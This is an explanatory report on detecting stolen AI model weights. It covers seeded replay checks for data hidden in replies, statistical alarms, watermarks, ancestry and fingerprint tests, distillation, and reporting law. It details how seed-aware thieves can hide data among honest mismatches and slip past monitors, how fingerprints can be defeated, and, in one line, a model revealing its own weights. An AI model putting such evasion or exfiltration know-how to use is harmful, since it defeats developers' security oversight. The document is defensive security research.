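Suppose a reply begins "Tomorrow will be", the temperature is 1, and the model has three plausible ways to continue:

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
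|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| warm | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| grey | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The seed prescribes "warm", although "sunny" has the highest score. If the recorded reply says "sunny", the mismatch is 3.7 − 3.2 = 0.5. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference, which is zero for a matching token, to measure how far a reply departs from the prescribed one.

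For this check, the computer that passes messages between customers and inference servers logs each request and reply, the seed, and the versions of the model and its code. The log must resist tampering. A separate verification server then draws a secret random sample of the logged replies.

The verification server runs the request and the recorded reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the scores at every position, each based on the text that the customer actually received. If the server wrote a new reply instead, a single different token would change the rest of the text. Reading the recorded reply also takes less compute, since a model typically reads three to ten times as many tokens per second as it writes. The server then regenerates the noise, finds the prescribed token at each position and scores any mismatch.

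Some other checks ignore the seed and compare the numbers that the model calculates internally. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a check can't show that the model wrote the text. A compromised server could make up a reply, run it through the real model and report the correct internal numbers.

The developer needs to replay only a small part of its traffic. If a fraction p of all replies contains hidden data, a random sample of n replies includes at least one of them with probability

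$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The necessary sample therefore depends on p and not on the size of the service. For example, a service might send out 1 terabyte of text a day in 500 million replies of 2 kilobytes each:

| Share of replies with hidden data | Sample needed for a 99% chance of including one | Most that the thief can send per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 10 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 100 megabytes |
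| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 1 megabyte |

A thief who uses very few replies can avoid a small sample, but at 1 megabyte a day, sending a 1-terabyte model would take more than 2,700 years. Even the largest sample in the table is less than 1% of the day's replies. But the developer also has to recognise an altered reply in the sample, which is harder than sampling one because unaltered replies contain mismatches too.

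### Why honest servers produce mismatches

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

AI chips make much smaller rounding errors, but they make them across an enormous number of additions. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing at once. The resulting differences in the scores are usually too small to matter, but if the two highest totals are 3.700 and 3.699, a tiny error can reverse their order, and an honest server then produces a different token from the verification server.

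Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when they fixed the seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three possibilities. Replies may vary more on commercial services than in a laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies in a tree that branched wherever they diverged. The tree branched at about 5% of its points, compared with only 0.2% for a Llama model run on their own machines.

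The size of a mismatch helps to separate rounding errors from tampering, because rounding rarely changes an honest server's choice of token unless two totals are almost equal. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that, on four models, honest servers mismatched at roughly 10% to 40% of the positions with the closest totals, but at fewer than 0.1% of those with the widest gaps.

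The check is more sensitive if the verification server uses the same chips and software as the inference servers. With matched equipment, Karvonen and colleagues could detect even small faults within a few thousand tokens. When they accepted replies from several kinds of equipment as honest, they still detected large faults, but on one model the normal variation hid the smallest ones. The drawback of using the same software, for a developer worried about intruders, is that the verification server may have the same security flaws as the inference servers.

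### How much data could still get through

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data that any method could hide without failing the check, rather than testing one method. If the check would accept only one token at some position, a thief can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. In general, a position with A acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ A bits, and adding up these amounts across all positions gives a limit for the whole reply.

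The check decides whether to accept each token by estimating how likely rounding errors alone were to produce it. A token is "safe" if this likelihood is above a threshold. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it is still among the model's highest-scoring candidates before the noise is added, and "dangerous" otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues added this ranking test because the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible result. In their main result, a suspicious token had to be among the top eight, so it could carry at most three bits, while a dangerous token could be anything in the vocabulary and carry about 16 bits.

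They tested the check on four models with published weights, the largest of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. That is about 0.08 bits per token, or one bit for every 12 or 13 tokens. The check was slightly weaker with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

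The false-alarm rate for this result is unclear, because it is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. The plots show the rate in percent, so a percent sign is probably missing from the abstract. Because the rate applies to each token, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm at 0.01%, but more than 99% would at 1%. Even the lower figure is based on at most 25 false alarms, since 500 replies of 500 tokens contain at most 250,000 tokens.

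Limiting hidden data to 0.5% of the replies' capacity slows a thief down by a factor of at least 200 if the thief could otherwise use all of that capacity. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In the calculation by Brown and colleagues, the thief could use only a tenth of each reply, so the same limit would slow the theft by a factor of 20, from 188 days to about ten years.

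The 188-day figure already includes 32-fold compression, but the 200-day figure includes none, because Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as impossible to compress. If a thief could shrink the weights 16-fold, the 200 days would fall to less than two weeks.

A larger service also gives the thief more text to use. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that replay checks leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, close to the limit for the Qwen model. But they calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days if each chip wrote about 1,500 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the cluster would produce roughly 100 terabytes of text a day, a hundred times as much as in the 200-day example. A regulator who hears that a check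 blocks 99.5% of hidden data therefore also needs to know how many tokens the servers produce.

### What the developer has to trust

The limit on hidden data holds only if several other parts of the system are secure:

| Assumption | What a thief could do if it is false |
|---|---|
| The log records every reply exactly as it left | Send one text and log another |
| The verification server works correctly | Make altered replies pass |
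| Nobody can predict or influence the sample | Hide data only in replies that the check will skip |
| Nobody can choose or influence the seeds | Send data through the choice of seeds |
| Replies are the only way out | Use another channel, such as the timing of messages |
| The verification server can't leak the weights | Steal its trusted copy |

An intruder who can take over an inference server may be able to take over the verification server as well. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the verification server, which is easier than isolating an inference server because it doesn't have to respond quickly and needs to send out only its findings. Different teams could also run several independent verification servers. If that costs too much, the developer could use a copy of its code from before the intruder arrived, but a developer that hasn't noticed an intruder doesn't know how far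 back to go.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the data centre's outside connections that would close some of the other channels. It would even out the timing of messages and overwrite message fields that could carry extra data. They designed it for international agreements on AI, in which neither side trusts the other's equipment. The device would also give an outside auditor hashes of all the data that enters or leaves. The auditor could later pick hashes at random and, without seeing the customers' text, demand that the developer replay the matching requests in a secure facility.

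Replaying cannot detect a theft if the trusted copy would write the same reply. For example, if a model revealed its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, the replay would match the recorded reply.

### Combining evidence from many replies

A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any one reply, so the developer has to combine evidence over time. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to do this. No single way of adding up the scores suits every case, since a thief might spread the data over one customer's replies, the first tokens of many customers' replies, or everything one chip produces.

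Repeated checks also lead to more false alarms. Suppose a security team tests honest traffic every day with a test that has a 1% false-alarm rate. After 100 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. The team could require stronger evidence before each daily test raises an alarm, but it would then miss more thefts.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead designed a running test that the team can check after every reply. They first define a suspicious reply, for example one with a mismatch at a position where the two highest totals were at least 0.5 apart. From replies that they know are honest, they then estimate q, an upper limit on how often this happens normally. The evidence of tampering starts at 1, and each new reply multiplies it by

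$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

A is 1 if the reply is suspicious and 0 if it is clean, and λ controls how strongly each reply affects the evidence. With q = 0.05 and λ = 2, a suspicious reply multiplies the evidence by 2.9 and a clean one by 0.9. If 5% of replies are suspicious, as expected, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

When traffic is honest, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching £200, however long the game lasts. So if the test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200, honest traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of ever triggering it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk of setting q too low, which makes 1% in total.

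If data hidden during a theft raised the share of suspicious replies from 5% to 20%, the evidence in this example would typically grow by about 14% per reply and reach 200 after about 40 replies. Five suspicious replies in a row would also be enough to reach 200.

The full test uses seven definitions of a suspicious reply, each with a different minimum gap between the totals. It keeps separate evidence for each definition and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. It also adjusts λ after every reply. If suspicious replies have not been more common than q so far, λ is zero and the next reply has no effect. An upper limit on λ prevents a single clean reply from reducing the evidence by more than half.

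### What the running test caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models. For each model, they calibrated the test on 250 honest replies and then ran it on replies to another 250 prompts. They simulated seed-blind thieves, who don't know the seed and so can't tell which token it prescribes, and seed-aware thieves, who know the seed and can make the mismatches resemble honest ones. They ran each seed-aware attack at three rates, the lowest about 0.01 hidden bits per token and the highest between 0.03 and 0.05.

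For each attack, the researchers put together 1,000 streams of 250 replies by drawing at random from the trial replies. The last three columns show the share of seed-aware streams that the test caught:

| Model | Honest replies with a mismatch | Median replies before a seed-blind alarm | Seed-aware, lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
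| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test caught every seed-blind stream and raised no false alarms on honest ones. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1,000 honest streams for each model all reuse the same 250 replies. The mathematical guarantee is better evidence that false alarms will be rare, if its assumptions hold.

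The seed-aware results are much less reassuring, especially for the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A small rounding error may change which sub-networks a token goes through and so have a larger effect on the scores. These two models had three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the others, including more at wide gaps, which made it easier for the thief to hide data among them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

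Some of the misses may have occurred because there were so few honest replies. The researchers used 125 of them to set the minimum gaps and the other 125 to estimate how often suspicious replies occur. Because q is a cautious upper limit, it is 5.6% even for an event that never happened in those 125 replies. With 12,500 replies, which a large service could easily collect, q would be about 0.06%, and a much smaller increase in suspicious replies could trigger the alarm. But more honest replies won't help if a thief's mismatches are no more frequent than honest ones at any of the seven gaps.

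Any theft that the test missed would be slow. At the highest rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.03 bits per token, a thief who controlled a terabyte of text a day could send out a little less than a gigabyte of hidden data daily. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take almost three years, or a little over two months if it were compressed 16-fold. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit into about 30 replies of the average length in the trial.

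The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the traffic, the model and the software stay as they were during calibration. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or engineers update the software, the normal number of mismatches can change and the developer may have to calibrate again. The servers must also have been free of intruders during calibration. Otherwise, mismatches caused by hidden data would count as normal.

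Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the earlier check by Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. It raised a false alarm on 98% to 100% of honest streams and missed every seed-blind attack. The number of tokens explains the false alarms. 250 honest replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would mark about seven as dangerous. The alarm missed the seed-blind attacks because the altered tokens were among the model's top candidates, so the check classed them as suspicious rather than dangerous. A rule that also counted suspicious tokens might have done better. The comparison shows that the earlier check needs a good way to combine its scores, but it doesn't refute the limit on hidden data, because that limit doesn't depend on this alarm.

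### Making the replay exact

If honest servers always gave exactly the prescribed reply, a single mismatch would reveal a fault or tampering. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that this is more achievable than it seems, because most of the apparent randomness comes from missing records. When he repeated a calculation with the same type of chip, software and number of simultaneous requests, the results were bit-for-bit identical, except in a few routines that add numbers in an order that depends on chance. Most of the information needed to repeat a calculation rarely changes, so the main addition to the server's logs is the number of requests it processed together at each step.

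The verification server wouldn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and used it to reproduce a complete pass through a 4-billion-weight model. A developer could replay replies on separate, simpler equipment without adding noise, which would ease the dilemma about matching hardware. But this is far from a test on a leading model that runs across many chips.

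Another approach is to make the server add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling. According to Cankaya, an early version by Thinking Machines reduced tokens per second by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 models. But *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes meant to make results repeatable in vLLM and SGLang, another program for running models, and found that both gave different scores under some conditions. Qin and colleagues then built their own program, with a mathematical proof that scheduling and memory management don't change the scores.

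Exact replay would remove the thief's cover, but the log, the seeds and the verification server would still have to be trustworthy.

### Whether developers use replay checks

No AI developer appears to have announced that it uses replay checks to look for stolen weights. The best public hint that someone has tried them is in the acknowledgements of the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, who thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings" but don't say where. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of that paper, of *DiFR* and of the work on the running test, so people at the company know the method well, though this doesn't show that Anthropic uses it.

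*EigenAI* (2026) describes the most similar commercial service, though its purpose is different. It reruns requests to settle disputes about whether a provider ran a model correctly. The replay must be exact, because if an honest provider's output could differ from the replay by even one bit, the service could not tell an honest provider from a dishonest one.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies, complicates these checks in practice. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any token that is likely enough, which gives a thief more tokens to choose from. The verification server also has to reproduce whichever procedure the developer uses. Rinberg et al. and Karvonen et al. both describe how to extend their checks to speculative decoding, but neither group tested this.

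Replay checks also find bugs, so developers have a reason to run them even if they aren't worried about theft. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug had prevented its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and the company didn't discover the bug for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues simulated similar faults, detected most of them, and published a version of their check that works with vLLM. The check can also reveal a provider that saves money by storing the weights less precisely than it claims. 300 tokens were enough to detect weights stored with 4 bits each instead of 16.

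### What a regulator could conclude from an alarm

An alarm means a server sent replies that the logged model, code and seed would probably not have produced. It doesn't establish that the replies contained hidden data, that the data came from the weights or that anyone received it. Rinberg and colleagues describe such alarms as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise". A bug, an undocumented software update or a faulty log could also trigger an alarm.

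The pattern of mismatches can help separate these explanations. If they began on every server just after an update, a bug is more likely than theft. If they occur on only one server that supposedly runs the same software as the others, investigators should isolate it and compare its code with the approved version. Mismatches that appear only in replies to a small group of accounts would be more worrying still, because few bugs depend on who the customer is. A regulator could ask the developer for these comparisons and for evidence that someone repeated the replay on a second trusted computer.

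A regulator can't run the check alone, because it requires the weights. The regulator would need either access to the developer's verification server or an independent auditor who controls the random sample and can watch the replay.

The developer can also use the log to work out the most data the thief could have taken. Suppose the alarm points to one server, which has produced a billion tokens since it was installed. At 16 bits per token, its replies could have carried at most 2 gigabytes of hidden data. A 3.6-terabyte model would take up 22.5 gigabytes even if compressed 160-fold, so the thief couldn't have sent a complete copy through that server's replies. The developer would still have to check whether other servers had sent the rest before ruling out a theft of the whole model through replies.

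## Recognising a stolen model outside the developer

A developer that misses a theft in its logs, decoys and checks on outgoing data may still discover it when the copy turns up elsewhere. An investigator can then compare the suspect model with the original. The developer can prepare by adding a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies their owner or the particular copy. The investigator can also look for a fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that makes a copy recognisable. Some fingerprints arise naturally during training, while developers plant others.

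All these methods require access to a suspect model, or at least to some text it generated. A thief who uses the copy only in private, as a state has good reason to do, exposes neither. Watermarks and fingerprints are therefore rarely the first sign of a theft, though they can confirm one that is already suspected.

The reliability of the comparison depends on whether the investigator has the suspect model's weights, can see the probabilities it gives to words, or can only read its replies.

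### A watermark in the weights

Brown and colleagues, who studied how far a thief could compress stolen weights, also tested a watermark that records a time and a place, such as the server that held the copy. The developer writes this as a 128-bit message and adds check bits to correct a limited number of errors later.

The developer then spreads the message over many weights. In the usual version of this technique, it secretly picks a large number of weights in one layer of the model and, for each bit, randomly assigns every chosen weight a plus or a minus. To write a one, it slightly raises the weights with a plus and lowers those with a minus. To write a zero, it does the opposite. Brown and colleagues changed each weight by

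$$\gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where R is the number of chosen weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer.

To read a bit, an investigator who knows the secret pattern multiplies each chosen weight by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results. The changes all shift the total in the same direction, by R × γ altogether, or 6σ√R. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a random total of about σ√R, so the mark is about six times as strong as the noise. With a million chosen weights, writing one bit changes each weight by only 0.6% of σ.

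Further training also changes the weights, which can damage the watermark. To limit this, Brown and colleagues calculated the direction in which a step of training would push the weights and removed any part of the watermark that lay along it. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, about 900,000 words. Fewer than 3% of the bits came out wrong, and the researchers recovered the whole message. Computing the watermark for one layer took 0.1 seconds on one AI chip.

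The 3% figure alone would not guarantee successful recovery of the message. The code adds 64 check bits to 447 bits of data, making 511 in total. A code of this type needs about nine check bits for each error it can correct, so 64 are enough for seven errors, or 1.4% of 511 bits. An error rate of 3% would mean about 15 errors. But the message is only 128 bits long, and if the developer leaves out the unused data bits, only 192 bits remain. Seven errors are 3.6% of 192 bits, so the shortened code could correct any error rate below 3%. The successful recovery would fit either a shortened code or an actual error rate well below 3%.

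A more important limitation is that the thief in this test did little to the weights. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal of the watermark. In their compression experiments, they repaired a damaged copy by training it on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A thief who had to smuggle the weights out slowly would probably compress and repair them the same way, and the published result doesn't show whether the watermark would survive that.

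A regulator also needs to know that the developer chose the secret pattern before seeing the suspect's weights, because anyone with enough freedom to choose the pattern's pluses and minuses afterwards could "find" any message in any model. The developer can rule this out by giving an auditor a hash of the pattern in advance, as it could with a list of decoys.

### Finding out which copy leaked

If every copy of a model contains a different message, the message in a stolen file shows which copy the thief took. Suppose a developer runs a model on 500 groups of servers and writes a new message into the weights each time a group loads them. If the message in a stolen file identifies group 212 and March 3, investigators can concentrate on that group's access logs from March 3 until its next load, though they still have to find out who copied the weights. The developer also has to mark the copies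 in storage, because a file stolen from there would otherwise contain no message.

Brown and colleagues designed the message for individual layers, so if a thief takes parts of the model from several servers, investigators might be able to trace different layers to different servers. But if the thief takes only a small piece of a layer from each of thousands of servers, no layer may contain enough of any one mark to identify the server.

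Marking complicates the replay checks that look for data hidden in replies. Because each copy's weights differ slightly, the verification server has to use the same marked version as the server that generated the reply. Otherwise, the differences between marks could add to the normal mismatches.

The best-known leak of a watermarked language model involved a customer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face in 2024. People who tried it suspected it came from the French developer Mistral, but didn't know whether the company, an employee or a customer had released it.

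VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, who wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model we trained". A quantised model stores each weight with fewer bits. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion of the leaked files on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had given the quantised version to its partners, which fits Mensch's wording.

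Mensch said that the leaked copy had a watermark and that the leaker worked for a customer, but he didn't say that the watermark led Mistral to that customer. Mistral could have identified the customer by asking the few that had the model. Mensch also didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different mark. The case shows why a developer might want to mark each copy differently. The customer had a legitimate copy, so Mistral's own access logs might have contained nothing unusual when the employee leaked it.

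### Testing whether two models share ancestry

An investigator who has both sets of weights can test whether two models are related without a planted mark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests based on the random weights from which training begins. It counts two models as independent if their training started from separately chosen ones, even if the developers used the same data.

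Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If a developer swaps two units together with their connections, the model still gives the same replies. Unit 17 in one model would therefore resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model only by chance, but it usually resembles unit 17 in a copy, even after the copy has been trained further.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. With only ten units, unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million cases. For each layer, the test calculates a p-value, the chance that unrelated models would match at least this well. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

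Zhu and colleagues tried this on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same architecture. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and none of their tests linked the two at a 1% false-alarm rate.

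A thief can defeat the simple version of this test by reordering the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed another version that first matches up corresponding units. It also works on models with different architectures and can identify individual layers copied from one model to another. It still recognised a relative of Llama 2 when the researchers retrained any one of 32 large components from scratch. However, its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee, although they behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

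Other methods that use the weights also do well. *SELF* (2025) reports that its method caught 97.9% of related models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, in a test on 65 models from seven families. Its main failure was a model with only a small proportion of another model's weights mixed in.

Shared ancestry doesn't prove theft. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the leaked Mistral model descended from Llama 2, but Meta had published Llama 2's weights for others to use. If a developer had never released the original or any model made from it, a regulator could conclude that somebody had copied weights, and would then have to find out whether it was a thief, a customer or a partner with permission.

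### When only word probabilities are available

Some AI services report how likely the model was to choose each word. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to test whether a suspect model was derived from another, without access to the suspect's weights. The method works because models memorise text from late in their training better than text from early on.

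Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so the order is unique to one training run. The investigator takes a sample of training passages and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. If the suspect model is derived from the developer's, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to passages from later in the run. A model trained independently should show no such trend, even if it was trained on the same text.

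The effect on any one passage is small, but a large sample makes it detectable. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.06 between probability and position would occur by chance only about once in a billion tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the method on more than 40 models that others had made by further training public models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was no more than about one in 100 million.

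This test requires no change to the model, and the developer can explain the test publicly without making it useless. But the developer has to keep an exact record of the training order and let the investigator see some of the training data. A thief's service may also hide its word probabilities. The investigator can try to estimate them from repeated replies, but that would take many more requests.

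### Secret trigger phrases

Often the investigator can only send questions to the suspected model and read its replies. A developer can prepare for this by training its model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. According to *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), ordinary users shouldn't trigger that answer by accident, the phrase should look like normal text, the model should work as well as before, and the answer should survive changes to the weights.

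A common version uses several phrases with the same secret answer. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) counts a model as marked if at least one of eight replies matches the secret answer exactly. A false match is very unlikely if the answer is unusual enough. For example, there are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, so a model that produced such strings at random would have about one chance in 26 billion of getting the right one in eight attempts.

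The developer could cheat by asking a rival's model thousands of strange questions and later presenting one of the answers as its own secret. As with the watermark, the developer should therefore give an auditor a hash of its phrases and answers before anyone suspects a theft.

A missing response to a trigger phrase is much weaker evidence than a correct one. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two older kinds of trigger phrase on three small models. After further training on unrelated conversations, one kind worked at most 40% of the time and the other never did. A newer kind, which puts a statistical pattern into the model's replies on a chosen subject, still worked every time.

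Even the newer methods may fail against someone trying to defeat them. Nasery and colleagues tested ten published fingerprints against a host that knew the general method but not the secret, and the host defeated 65% to 100% of the checks while keeping the model useful. A regulator shouldn't treat a failed trigger phrase as evidence that a model wasn't stolen.

### Natural fingerprints in replies

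If the developer planted nothing in the model to identify it, an investigator can sometimes recognise a copy by comparing how the two models normally behave. According to Nasery and colleagues, people used such comparisons in 2024 to expose Llama3-V as an unacknowledged version of another public model, and Llama3-V was eventually withdrawn.

The main difficulty is that unrelated models can be very alike. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that they may share public knowledge and so answer natural questions identically. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, predicted text less like Llama 2 than two models with no shared ancestry did. Further training on code had changed its behaviour but left clear evidence of its origin in the weights.

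*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether the suspect model agrees with the developer's model significantly more often than unrelated control models do. The result depends on the choice of controls. If they were all trained on data unlike the developer's, a rival's model that was merely trained on similar data could be mistaken for a stolen copy.

Another approach is to compare how two models' replies change when the prompt changes. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) took four programming prompts and made four versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They collected ten replies to every original and every altered version, 200 per model. They then used a program to convert the replies to numbers representing their meaning, and compared how the typing errors shifted each model's replies.

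In a test with 13 original models and 149 suspects, this method caught 40% of the models derived from an original, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The other methods tested that used only the suspect's replies caught between 25% and 37%, and one that used the suspect's weights caught 63%.

The developer can do better by using its own model to score the replies. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the suspect model answers a set of questions. The developer's model and three unrelated public models each calculate how likely they would have been to write each token of the answers. A small neural network then uses the results to classify the suspect as closer to the developer's model or to one of the others. With a 3% false-alarm rate, the test caught between 54% and 100% of the copies and modified versions of six public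 models. The largest of these had 20 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

| What the investigator has | Evidence | Related models caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights | Order of matching units | All 69 pairs | Set by the investigator |
| Both sets of weights | Numbers calculated from the weights | 97.9% | 1% |
| Suspect's word probabilities | Memory of the training order | All but six of more than 40 | One in 100 million |
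| Suspect's replies | Probabilities from the developer's own model | 54% to 100% | 3% |
| Suspect's replies | Changes caused by typing errors | 40% | 1% |

The rows come from different sets of models, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between the methods that use weights and those that use only replies is large enough to matter in an investigation. Suppose a developer uses the method in the last row to test 200 outside models, one of which is a stolen copy. The method would raise false alarms on about two of the other 199 and have only a 40% chance of detecting the stolen one. On average, only about one alarm in six would be correct. An alarm based on replies is therefore weak grounds for an accusation, but it is a good reason to ask for the suspect's weights.

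### Telling theft from distillation

Distillation can also give a rival a model that resembles the developer's, without access to its weights. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation. Headlines about stolen AI secrets can be misread as reports that the companies took weights.

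The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

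The advisory's summary describes requests sent through ordinary accounts, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. It doesn't allege that anyone stole weights. The agencies tell developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person would need.

The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. This may be a drafting error and doesn't undermine the general accusation, but a regulator relying on the list should ask for the records behind it.

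An investigator can separate the two explanations by looking for evidence that only one of them would normally produce:

| Evidence | If the rival copied the weights | If the rival used distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry test on the weights | Shows a relationship | Shows none |
| Watermark in the weights | Present unless training or removal destroyed it | Absent |
| Secret trigger phrase | Often works | Normally fails, because nobody asked the secret question |
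| Similar replies | Likely | Likely |
| Developer's request logs | May show nothing unusual | Should show very many requests |

The ancestry test is the most useful of these for telling stolen weights from a distilled model, because Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if its training began from its own random weights. The test based on training order is less suitable, because a distilled model is trained on text the developer's model generated and could in principle pick up faint traces of that model's training order.

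DeepSeek, Alibaba and several of the other companies have published the weights of many of their models, so an American developer can run an ancestry test on those models without anyone's permission. A negative result would be evidence that the tested model was not built from stolen weights, but it would be little evidence about models the company keeps private. A company that had stolen weights would have good reason not to publish a model built from them.

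A thief could also combine theft with distillation by training a new model on the replies of a stolen one. The new model's weights would show no relationship to the original's, and the developer's logs would contain no matching requests because the stolen copy ran on the thief's own computers. A close resemblance in behaviour without any requests in the logs would be suspicious, but the resellers described in the advisory make it hard to establish that a company sent none.

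### Finding something to test

Developers can test models that anyone can download or use over the internet. To examine a model on a government's private servers, they would need a leak, a defector, an intelligence operation or a court order that the government would obey.

A thief may keep the model private but let others see some of the text it writes. For example, a state might use it to write propaganda posts or deceptive emails. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two tests for this situation, neither of which requires access to the model.

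The simpler test checks whether the suspicious text overlaps more with passages from late in the developer's training run than with earlier ones. It needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text. The other test needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to go back to a checkpoint and repeat the last part of training, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order. If the original model assigns a higher probability to the suspicious text than the retrained versions do, the text probably came from the original or a model derived from it. GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million, so repeating the last 1% would cost about $780,000 for each version.

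Even a clear match wouldn't prove theft, because a customer could have produced the same text through the developer's own service. The developer would have to search its logged replies for the text. If the logs were complete and contained no matching reply, a copy outside the developer's control would become a serious possibility. However, someone could still have edited a real reply, or the text could have come from a distilled model.

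## What regulators can learn from reports and audits

Most of the evidence described so far is on the developer's own machines. A regulator can get it by requiring developers to report thefts or by sending auditors to look for it. Existing reporting duties would miss many silent leaks, because they apply only after someone has been physically harmed or the developer suspects a theft.

### What developers have to report

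California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, exfiltration of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

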